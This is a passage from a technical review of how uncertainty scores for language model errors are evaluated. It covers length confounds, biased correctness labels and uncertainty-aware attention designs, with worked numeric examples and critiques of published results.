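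Misbeliefs are sometimes detectable. In one example from Vazhentsev and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B answered that Mozart composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", which is a French folk song, and one head's attention to the preceding token dropped at the wrong name. But across all the TruthfulQA answers from Qwen-2.5 7B, RAUQ's ranking was slightly worse than random, and ranking by sequence probability was worse still. Some methods that compare several sampled replies did clearly better, so the model's other answers contained useful information about its mistakes.

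A misleading context can also reduce uncertainty without making an answer more correct. In the stories that Takmaz and colleagues used, "Megan again ate an apple" is equally incoherent whether or not the story has already mentioned an apple she didn't eat. Yet all ten models tested assigned "apple" a higher probability when it had been mentioned. That probability was still lower than in the coherent stories, so the models were at least partly sensitive to the incoherence. But an uncertainty score based on token probabilities would show less uncertainty about the incoherent sentence merely because a matching word occurred nearby.

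### A score that only measures length

A nuisance factor is most harmful when it is related to both the score and the errors. In an invented example, a model gives 500 short answers, 10% of them wrong, and 500 long answers, 40% of them wrong. Every long answer has a higher uncertainty score than every short one, but among answers of the same length, the scores are random. The same problem could occur with any score that rises with length.

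There are 250 wrong and 750 right answers, which make 187,500 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

| Wrong answer | Right answer | Pairs | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Short | Long | 15,000 | 0 |
| Short | Short | 22,500 | 11,250 |
| Long | Long | 60,000 | 30,000 |

In total, 131,250 pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.70, comparable to many published results for attention scores. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

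The score can also pass a calibration test. Mapping every low score to a 10% chance of error and every high score to 40% gives an expected calibration error of zero on these answers, both overall and within each length group. But the mapped scores can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one of the same length.

The score has some use in this setting. A system that answered only the half of the questions with the lowest scores would cut its error rate from 25% to 10%, but it could do the same by counting tokens, without looking at attention. The score also stops working if answers become long for a different reason. Suppose the operator tells the model to explain its answers in full, and the questions that used to get short answers now get long ones with no change in accuracy. Their scores move into the upper range, where the map assigns a 40% chance of error, although only 10% of these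 answers are wrong.

### Finding out whether length explains the result

Stratifying means dividing the answers into groups of similar length and calculating AUROC within each one. In the example, AUROC is about 0.50 in both groups, so the score does no better than chance among answers of similar length. However, AUROC can vary considerably by chance. With 50 wrong and 450 right answers, a random score has an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples. In real data, lengths also vary within each group, so length can still affect the AUROC of a broad group such as "over 100 tokens".

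Matching compares each wrong answer with a right answer of the same length and counts how often the wrong one has the higher score. The example allows 250 such pairs, 50 short and 200 long, and the wrong answer would have the higher score in about half of them. The pairs can also match on other properties, such as the subject of the question, if there are enough right answers.

A third approach adjusts the score for length. If the short answers have scores between 0 and 1 and the long ones between 2 and 3, the averages are 0.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the group's average from each score leaves values between −0.5 and 0.5 in both groups, and the overall AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A related check fits one classifier on length alone and another on length and the attention score. Here both would have an AUROC of 0.70 on new answers, so the attention score doesn't improve the prediction. With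 real data, the adjustment may need to be a curve, because entropy often grows with the logarithm of length and a straight line would fit it poorly.

Tests of uncertainty scores could borrow stronger comparisons that several recent studies use for other purposes. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) measures how attention entropy changes with context length, using the last 16 tokens of each of 100 passages. Longer versions of a passage add only earlier text, so the final 8,000 tokens are identical at every length. A head that weights all tokens equally would gain about 2.1 nats of entropy when the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. An error study could add irrelevant text before a question in the same way and record both the score and the answer. If the score rises while accuracy stays the same, the rise is due to length.

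*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) studies how output entropy per token varies with reply length, and calculates the correlation separately for each prompt. This avoids comparing long replies to one prompt with short replies to another. A similar test for errors could sample several answers to each question and compare the uncertainty of the right and wrong ones. Differences in difficulty between questions then couldn't explain the result, although differences in answer length still could. The test would only use questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it would leave out errors that the model repeats every time.

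Li and colleagues apply a similar control to tokens by ranking attention entropy only among tokens of the same reply, which avoids comparing replies of different length or difficulty. This works better for studying wrong tokens than for studying whole answers, because some tokens in every reply will rank as uncertain even if the answer is correct.

Controlling for length can also remove useful signal. A model may write a long answer because it is struggling, trying one approach after another, and its attention may spread for the same reason. Comparing only answers of equal length would then discard part of the relation between attention and error. The pooled AUROC measures how well the score ranks answers of all lengths together, and the within-length AUROC measures what the score adds to a token count. The within-length AUROC is missing for HeadEntropy on mathematics problems, where length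 alone has separated right answers from wrong ones about as well in other models.

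## How biased correctness labels distort the result

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detection methods, graded Mistral-7B's answers to 3,610 real search queries from the NQ-Open dataset in two ways. Under ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, 7.8% were correct. Under GPT-4o mini, a language model used as a judge, 39.0% of the same answers were correct. The model's "actual error rate" was therefore 92% or 61%, and no single set of predicted error probabilities can match both. Probabilities that average 61% would match the judge's error rate overall but understate the ROUGE error rate by 31 percentage points.

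Researchers call the rule that produces a correctness label a correctness function. Every calibration error and AUROC value depends on this function, and its mistakes can affect these results as much as the uncertainty score itself.

### How word overlap marks an answer

The most common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer counts as correct if its F1 reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5.

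*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replies with a twelve-word sentence that ends in the right year, 1813, and the reference answer is just "1813". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15 and ROUGE marks the answer wrong. A reply of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, so a cut-off of 0.3 rejects every such reply of six words or more. Wrong answers can also pass. For example, "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

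### Random mistakes and mistakes with a shared cause

Santilli and colleagues work out what label mistakes do to AUROC in two cases. In the first, the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score: among answers that are really right, the mislabelled ones have the same scores as the rest, and likewise among answers that are really wrong. Their formula for this case can be rearranged as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

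Here $a$ is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Imperfect labels pull AUROC towards 0.5. As long as $a + b$ is above 1, every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same apart from sampling noise.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$:

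$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, an AUROC of 0.83 becomes 0.76, which agrees with the first formula when half the answers are wrong. The drop is larger when errors are rare. If only 10% of answers are wrong, the same flip rate produces as many false "wrong" labels as true ones, and the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.66.

In the second case, the same factor affects both the labeling errors and the uncertainty score. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and an overlap metric marks half of the correct long answers as wrong.

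| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Right, but labelled wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Labelled wrong in total | 10 | 30 |
| Labelled right | 40 | 20 |

Score A is higher for every long answer than for any short one, and is otherwise random. Its true AUROC is 0.50, because long and short answers have the same error rate. Under the metric's labels, 1,700 of the 2,400 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

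Score B has a true AUROC of 0.80 and is unrelated to length, so the label mistakes are random with respect to B. All the answers labelled right are right, but only half of those labelled wrong are wrong, so $a + b - 1$ is 0.5 and B's AUROC falls to 0.65. This is lower than A's AUROC, even though A is useless for detecting errors. A score that fell with length as A rises would get an AUROC of 0.29.

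The biased labels also distort calibration. They put the error rate at 20% for short answers and 60% for long ones, so a calibration map fitted to score A would predict those two rates. Its ECE would be zero on new answers labelled by the same metric. Measured against the true labels, its probabilities are 40 percentage points too high for the long answers, which make up half of the total, so its ECE is 0.20. Testing on held-out data can't reveal this error, because the held-out labels have the same bias.

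Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could be another shared cause besides length, since unfamiliar wording might both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

### Two re-evaluations with different labels

To see how often this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four models with about seven billion parameters each. They labelled the answers with seven correctness functions. Three measured word overlap, and two compared embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent a text's meaning. The other two used models as judges. One was AlignScore, the text-agreement model also used in the tests of RAUQ, and the other was Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model prompted to compare the answer with the reference.

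Changing only the correctness function changed which uncertainty methods ranked highest. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers moved the most. Baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in the answer were competitive under the overlap and embedding labels but came last under both judging models.

Four people then rated each of 450 randomly chosen answers. The two judging models' labels matched these ratings best. Most of the overlap and embedding metrics matched them poorly at the usual cut-offs, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. ROUGE-L recall did better because it doesn't account for answer length, but a model could score well on it by listing several answers. The ranking of the uncertainty methods was also more stable under the two judging models and ROUGE-L recall.

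*The Illusion of Progress* compared correctness labels from ROUGE-L with those from GPT-4o mini as a judge, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets. The table shows AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers.

| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore (similarity of hidden states across sampled answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
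| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's performance, calculated by dividing the difference by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. This drop is among the largest in the paper. For Llama on trivia questions, perplexity's performance rose from 0.733 to 0.789 under the judge, so ROUGE doesn't inflate every score.

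The AUROC of 0.852 may come from treating low perplexity, rather than high, as the sign of an error. In a separate analysis, Mistral's perplexity tended to fall as answers got longer, with a correlation of −0.42. ROUGE mostly rejected long answers, so high perplexity should have predicted errors with an AUROC below 0.5. Yet none of the paper's AUROC values for detection methods is below 0.5, though many are close to it. This suggests that the evaluation reversed any score whose AUROC would otherwise have been below 0.5. If so, the 0.852 would mostly reflect answer length.

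A further experiment changed answer length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. This added no new facts, but four repetitions raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Length-only baselines under better labels

Better labels reduce the apparent value of answer length but don't remove it. In the table above, length still beats perplexity under the judge. *The Illusion of Progress* also tested the average length of ten sampled answers, with example answers in the prompt. Averaged over the three datasets, this score's AUROC under the judge was 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama it was 0.721, clearly below semantic entropy at 0.773 and perplexity at 0.784.

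This result is better than the last-place ranking that Santilli and colleagues found, perhaps because the prompts differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. The other study asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so a long reply may be a sign of hedging.

Refusals may also contribute, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors and they are longer than one-word answers. With example answers in the prompt, Llama declined 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, more than a quarter of its errors by the judge's labels. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral declined only 11 of 3,842 trivia questions and the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.729 there.

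Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that answer length still helps predict correctness. When they averaged results over several judging models, length was among the best three of 14 methods in 31% of comparisons. So even if the labels are good, there is little evidence that an attention score is useful unless it beats a token count.

### The case for judging models, and its limits

A judging model can accept a paraphrase and ignore harmless extra words. The 450 human ratings are the best evidence that this makes its labels more accurate. But the raters were told to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge, so if the reference was wrong, their label was wrong too.

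The human study in *The Illusion of Progress* is weaker evidence. Three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, and the paper reports that their ratings had an agreement of 0.723 with the judge and 0.142 with ROUGE. According to the paper's appendix, the sample consisted of answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Such a sample shows which label human raters tend to agree with when the two differ, but it can't show how often either label is wrong across all answers.

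The reported figures don't fit that description either. If two methods disagree about every answer, exactly one of them flags each real hallucination, so their recalls must sum to 1. The paper reports a recall of 0.957 for each. It also describes ROUGE's precision as high, but its table gives 0.401. The direction of the result agrees with the larger study, but the exact values are unreliable.

Judges also make mistakes that vary with the prompt, the model and chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04 with a single judge, which is as large as many of the differences between uncertainty methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

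Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a correctness function that favours it. In the same study, perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of comparisons under the averaged judges, but in 44% when the researchers deliberately picked the labels that favoured it.

A judge related to the model under test could bring back the shared bias. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because their mistakes may then coincide. Using two models from one family might cause a milder form of this problem. If both had learned the same misconception, the tested model could state it with low uncertainty and the judge could mark it correct, which would make the score look better than it is. Including a reference answer in the judge's prompt should reduce the risk. In the study with 450 ratings, Qwen2.5-72B judged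 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and still agreed well with people, so the problem was probably small there. However, all the rated answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, so this agreement can't be compared with agreement on another model's answers.

Whether a refusal should count as an error depends on what the score is for. A clinic that wants to catch false medical advice has little use for a score that flags "I don't know", but such a score will look better if refusals are counted as errors.

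### The labels behind the attention results

The two re-evaluations tested scores based on output probabilities, repeated answers and hidden states. They didn't test any scores computed from attention weights, such as attention entropy, so the size of the distortion for attention scores is unknown. These scores could be affected too, because some of them rise with text length even when nothing is wrong.

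| Study | How it labelled answers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | exact match with the reference, option or label | rejecting right answers in other words |
| van Dijk | text match, option letter or final number | accepting wrong answers that mention the right one; rejecting replies cut off early |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | AlignScore for most tasks, COMET for translation, accuracy for multiple choice and mathematics; cut-offs for AUROC | errors of the scoring model; choice of cut-off |

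Ostmeier and colleagues graded answers by exact matching rather than with a judge model so that their results would be reproducible. To limit grading errors, they asked for answers of one to three words on trivia and one to five words on HotpotQA, but not every model complied. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 48 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B's averaged 19, and both models scored 38%. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B averaged 8 and 11 tokens and scored 57% and 58%. The wordier models may have known less, but exact matching may also have rejected some of their right answers for being too long. If so, a classifier trained on those labels would partly learn to detect wordiness.

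For trivia questions, van Dijk accepted any reply that contained one of the listed answers. This avoids ROUGE's penalty for long replies but introduces a smaller bias in their favor, because a longer reply is more likely to include an accepted answer by accident. The limits on reply length, which were 32 tokens for trivia, 8 for the multiple-choice questions and 256 for GSM8K, work against long replies. Replies cut off before the final number might help explain why the classifier's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.945 for Qwen3-4B but below 0.8 for the other two models, and counting them would settle this. The HeadEntropy study may also have cut off replies this way.

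Vazhentsev and colleagues relied mainly on AlignScore, which agreed well with human ratings in question answering and depended little on length. For summaries, they used it to compare the output with the source document, a task the human ratings didn't cover. When they compared attention to the preceding token in right and wrong answers, they included only answers scoring above 0.9 or below 0.1, so the difference is probably smaller across all answers.

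On SciQ, RAUQ and sequence probability both did far better than perplexity. Those two scores tend to rise with answer length, while perplexity corrects for it, so length may well have predicted AlignScore's ratings on this dataset. The longer answers may really have been worse, or AlignScore may have rated them lower just for being longer. Human ratings of a few hundred SciQ answers, both long and short, could distinguish these explanations.

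## Attention layers and added modules designed to report uncertainty

The attention scores in the previous sections come from models that were not designed to report uncertainty. Researchers have also changed the attention layers, or added a module, so that the network produces an uncertainty estimate. Some of these designs output a new number, which needs the same tests as attention entropy before it can be used as a probability of error. Others adjust the probabilities that the output layer gives to the possible answers. Better calibration of those probabilities is useful, but it doesn't show that any number inside the attention layers matches an error rate.

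Of the designs below that output a new uncertainty score, only the uncertainty head comes with a test against actual errors, and that test measures how well the score ranks wrong outputs as more uncertain than correct ones. Several of the others lower the ECE of the output probabilities, but temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter after training, often lowers it more.

### Sampling the attention weights

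In an early approach, *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*, Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) added random noise to each attention head's raw scores before the softmax, so the attention weights differed every time the model ran. They ran the model ten times on the same input and used the spread of its predictions as the measure of uncertainty. A second version also rebuilt each key from a random mixture of learned vectors.

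The second version, trained on film reviews, classified new film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 87.63%. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.017 percentage points. On customer reviews, which it had not seen in training, accuracy was 67.14% and the standard deviation was 0.400. Pei and colleagues consider more variation desirable on unfamiliar text, because a model should be less certain about it.

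However, the film test had 25,000 reviews and the customer test had 500, and accuracy varies more from run to run on a smaller test set. If the random changes affected each review independently, a test set 50 times smaller would make the standard deviation about seven times larger. In one setting of the simpler version, it rose by almost exactly that factor, from 0.092 to 0.634. The rise in the second version was much larger, so test size probably doesn't explain all of it. But the standard deviation of accuracy describes a whole test set, while a user needs to know how uncertain a single answer is. The paper lists the spread for ten example sentences but doesn't measure whether predictions with a wider spread were wrong more often.

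### Treating attention scores as evidence

Ji, Song and Huang (2025), in *Credal Transformer*, argue that the softmax discards information about uncertainty when it turns raw scores into a single list of weights. Their design keeps some of that information by treating each raw score as an amount of evidence. For a head that can see $L$ tokens with raw scores $s_j$, the calculation has four steps:

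$$e_j = \exp(s_j), \qquad \alpha_j = e_j + 1, \qquad \hat{a}_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}, \qquad U = \frac{L}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

The first step makes the evidence $e_j$ positive. The numbers $\alpha_j$ then define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of weights that sum to one. They act roughly like counts, so a larger total means a narrower range of plausible lists. The head uses the average list, $\hat{a}$, as its attention weights. The uncertainty $U$ is the number of tokens divided by the total of the $\alpha_j$. Since that total is $L$ plus all the evidence, the formula simplifies to

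$$U = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{e}}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average evidence per token. $U$ therefore depends only on the average, and how the evidence divides among the tokens has no effect on it.

| Raw scores | Attention weights | Uncertainty $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 each | 0.50 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0.25 each | 0.047 |
| (4.35, 0, 0, 0) | 0.93, then 0.02 each | 0.047 |

Adding 3 to every score in the first row cuts the uncertainty by a factor of ten but doesn't change the attention weights. The second and third rows have the same uncertainty, although one head splits its attention among four tokens and the other concentrates it on one. Ji and colleagues say that low or conflicting evidence makes the distribution diffuse. Low evidence does, but the second row has strong evidence for four competing tokens and a low $U$.

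The first comparison has a reasonable defence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 would both estimate a 50% chance of heads, but the second person has more reason to trust the estimate, and a measure of evidence should reflect that difference. However, raw attention scores are products of learned vectors, not observations like coin tosses. For $U$ to work as intended, training would have to make the scores high when the model's answer is well supported and low when it isn't.

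The paper describes no term in the training objective that ties total evidence to correctness. Training still affects the level of the scores indirectly, because the added 1 makes the weights more equal when the evidence is small. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the largest weight is 0.59, and adding 3 to each score raises it to 0.66. Training therefore favours high scores in a head that needs sharp attention, whether or not the answer is right.

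Length is a nuisance factor for $U$, as it is for attention entropy. If one token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0, $U$ is 0.06 with ten tokens and 0.47 with a thousand.

In the reported test, Ji and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial sequences with a fixed, noisy pattern and then measured the average uncertainty in its last layer. It was 0.0415 for new sequences with the same pattern, and 0.1378 and 0.1953 for random sequences from two different distributions. They had predicted this order. But they report no error rate for any of the three groups, and a random sequence may not have a right answer at all. They also don't report the spread within each group, so the averages don't show how often a sequence with the familiar pattern scored higher than a random one. They include no calibration curve, and nothing suggests that an uncertainty of 0.1953 should mean a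 20% chance of error.

The abstract also claims fewer confident errors on unanswerable questions, but the paper doesn't name the dataset or give a figure. The design adds only 4.4% to the time a model takes to answer.

This design borrows from evidential methods, which usually apply the Dirichlet distribution to a model's output. In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) briefly criticise these methods as scalable but less accurate than sampling, because they rely on biased approximations and restrictive assumptions about the form of the uncertainty. Moving the method into the attention layer creates a further problem, because attention weights don't predict an observed outcome that they could be checked against.

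### A small network that reads the attention maps

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, leave the language model unchanged and train a second, much smaller transformer to spot its errors. They call it an uncertainty head, although it is a separate module and not one of the model's attention heads. It scores individual claims, such as the number of awards a singer has won, in these steps:

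1. For every token in the reply, the module collects the attention weights on the few tokens just before it, from every head in every layer. Two to five preceding tokens worked best. It adds the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.
2. A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector, and a marker shows whether the token belongs to the claim in question.
3. A transformer processes the vectors for the whole reply, so the score for a claim can depend on its context.
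4. The module averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means the claim is more likely to be false.

The module has about 10 million parameters and adds 5% to the computing time. To train it, Shelmanov and colleagues had the language model write biographies, then used GPT-4o to split them into claims and label each claim. They tested the module on biographies and on seven other subjects.

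Their metric was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that get flagged. A random score has a PR-AUC equal to the overall share of false claims, so the first column below also shows how often the model, Mistral 7B, was wrong.

| Subject | Random score | Output entropy | Lookback ratio classifier | Uncertainty head |
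|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty head beats the other three scores on every subject, including those not used in its training. This is a better result than in the transfer tests of HeadEntropy and other trained classifiers described earlier, where most or all of the gain from training disappeared. However, the new subjects were fairly similar to the training subject, since every prompt was a request for facts about something famous. The shift between subjects was therefore smaller than the shift from trivia to medical exams.

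The module, trained only on English biographies generated by Gemma 2 9B, also worked in other languages. Its PR-AUC was 0.44 in German, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.58 in Russian, compared with 0.22, 0.44 and 0.44 for output entropy. The lookback ratio classifier did equally well in Russian.

Attention seems to contribute to this performance. On biographies held out for tuning, a module that read attention weights and token probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.642, while one that read only hidden states had 0.582. Adding hidden states to the first module lowered its PR-AUC to 0.589, apparently because of overfitting. The comparison doesn't include a module that read only token probabilities, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the attention weights. Shelmanov and colleagues also found that the attention weight on the previous token was most strongly linked to false claims, which fits the pattern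 behind RAUQ, though the link was positive in some heads and negative in others.

All of these results concern ranking. The module's output looks like a probability, and its training objective would normally favour calibrated values, but it may be miscalibrated for two reasons. First, Shelmanov and colleagues tuned the weight given to false claims in training. If false claims counted three times as much as true ones, a group of claims with a 20% error rate would get a score of about 0.43. Second, error rates differ between subjects. A module fitted to biographies, where 29% of claims were false, could easily overstate the risk for movies, where 10% were. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims, so any systematic mistakes it made could make the module look better than it is.

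### Damping attention with dropout

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) changes attention in BERT-family models, which read and classify text, without retraining them. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but UAT-LITE keeps it on and runs the model several times, usually ten.

Each token starts as a vector, and dropout changes that vector slightly in every run. The token's uncertainty $u$ is the standard deviation of each entry across the runs, averaged over all the entries. In the default version, a token with uncertainty $u_i$ has all its raw attention scores reduced by the same factor:

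$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij}\, e^{-\lambda u_i}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The model averages the raw output scores from all the runs and converts the average into probabilities.

Hossain and colleagues describe this as reducing the influence of unstable tokens, but the default formula instead flattens an unstable token's attention to other tokens. For example, halving raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Another version shrinks the scores of the tokens that receive attention. This is closer to the description, but a negative score still moves towards zero and gains weight.

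Token uncertainty is a doubtful measure. The method calculates it before the first attention step, so it can't reflect what the other words in the sentence mean. When Hossain and colleagues multiplied all the token vectors by a constant, which should barely affect the order of their standard deviations, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.23 with the old one. Much of the ranking may therefore be noise from the random dropout. They also compared token uncertainty with the entropy of the model's output, but not with the model's errors. The rank correlation with entropy was 0.37 on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but −0.02 on SQuAD 2.0, where it judges whether a passage answers a question.

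They did test the output probabilities. The table shows ECE for these two tasks and for SST-2, which is classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without changes | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Ten runs with ordinary dropout | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| BERT with temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
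| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The abstract reports an average reduction of about 20%, but the unrounded averages, 0.1072 and 0.0964, give a reduction of 10%. Averaging the relative changes on the three tasks gives only 6%, because ECE rose by 14% on SST-2. The 20% figure is close to the 22% reduction on MNLI alone and to a 21% improvement in a separate experiment on SQuAD.

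It's also unclear whether the change to attention helps, because two controls support opposite conclusions. Ordinary dropout with ten runs had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three tasks. Hossain and colleagues point to the other control, which used the same dropout rates as UAT-LITE without changing attention and had a higher average ECE, 0.116. The results for UAT-LITE vary even more between experiments. Its ECE on SQuAD was 0.165 in the main results, between 0.064 and 0.070 in a test of its settings, and above 0.33 in a test of different definitions of token uncertainty.

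Calibration improved, but ranking did not, as measured by AURC (lower is better). AURC rose from 0.145 to 0.148 on MNLI and fell from 0.319 to 0.318 on SQuAD. It rose on three of four datasets unlike the training data and stayed the same on the fourth.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that temperature scaling calibrates output probabilities better than UAT-LITE on familiar data. They present the two methods as complementary, since UAT-LITE changes how the model gathers information and temperature scaling only adjusts the result. The averages in the table show no benefit from combining them. On a set of medical exam questions, the combination had a much better ECE of 0.0006, but the model answered only 25% of the questions correctly, and its AURC of 0.749 was about what a random order would give, so its confidence was useless for choosing which answers to check. With ten runs, UAT-LITE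 took about 23 times as long as the unchanged model.

### Attention with a mean and a variance

Some Bayesian designs treat the attention in each head as a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a mean and a variance at each point. The mean replaces the head's usual output, and the variance indicates how uncertain that output is. The network can then draw random samples from the distribution defined by the mean and variance and pass them to later layers.

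Dao and colleagues tested an earlier design of this kind, sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), on small image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was 1.9%, compared with 12.5% for an ordinary vision transformer, but its accuracy was lower, at 76% compared with 84%. They warn that a low ECE can be misleading, because random guessing among ten equally common classes is perfectly calibrated.

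That objection doesn't apply to CIFAR-100. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 52.8% and 52.9%, and almost the same AURC, but SGPA had an ECE of 10.3% and the ordinary model 30.7%. Temperature scaling reduced the ordinary model's ECE to 17.1%, still higher than SGPA's. The CIFAR-100 result is the best for Bayesian attention in the study. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, SGPA made hardly any difference.

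Dao and colleagues argue that such designs treat each attention layer separately and do not track how uncertainty in one layer affects the next. Their method, DIRECTOR, regroups the steps of a trained network so that every block ends with attention. It then runs this network and records the mean and variance at the end of each block. Next, it trains one small network both to reproduce all of these steps in order and to classify the input. To make a prediction, the small network starts from the input and draws a random sample at each step until it reaches the final features. The idea comes from diffusion models, which generate images through a similar series of random steps.

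DIRECTOR lowered the ordinary vision transformer's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 9.7% and raised its accuracy from 83.8% to 85.7%. When a model is overconfident, higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and correctness even if confidence stays the same, so the gain in accuracy could account for about two-thirds of the drop in ECE. Ranking improved slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.864 to 0.879. Both models did much worse on blurred and otherwise corrupted versions of the images, where ECE was 24.3% without DIRECTOR and 22.3% with it.

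ECE fell most in a larger vision transformer, from 18.0% to 1.6%. The original model was right 97.9% of the time, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 2.1 points. Most of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence. Scaling by a single temperature can often correct that, but the comparison doesn't include it.

These tests measure the final class probabilities, so they don't show whether errors are more likely when the variance in an attention layer is large.

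### A separate temperature for each image

*Calibration Attention* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that, despite its name, doesn't use attention weights. Many vision transformers summarize the whole image in a vector. *Calibration Attention* adds a small network that takes this vector as input and outputs a temperature for that image. The model then divides its raw class scores by this temperature, as in ordinary temperature scaling.

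The added network starts with a temperature of 1 for every image and trains together with the rest of the model. The training objective includes a Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The temperature doesn't affect which class ranks first for a given set of raw scores, but because it varies between images, it can change which predictions have the highest confidence. Temperature scaling changes this very little.

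Results varied with the training method and dataset. On CIFAR-100, a vision transformer already trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 6.9%, and the added network lowered it to 4.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with two other training objectives, the added network raised ECE from 4.4% to 9.2% and from 2.5% to 13.6%. Temperature scaling then brought both below 2%, so the miscalibration was mostly in the overall level of confidence.

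Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the single temperature with a Dirichlet output, the type of distribution the Credal Transformer uses for attention. On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet version had an ECE of 7.3%, compared with 2.5% for the single temperature. This comparison may be unfair to the evidential approach, because the 2.5% matches a result the paper reports elsewhere for a variant that reads the average of the image patches. The standard version, which reads the summary vector, had an ECE of about 8.3% with ordinary training.

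### Comparison with temperature scaling

An uncertainty-aware design is more complicated than temperature scaling, so it should achieve something temperature scaling can't. The table compares the ECE of each original model and its modified version, before and after temperature scaling.

| Design and test | Original | Original, scaled | Modified | Modified, scaled |
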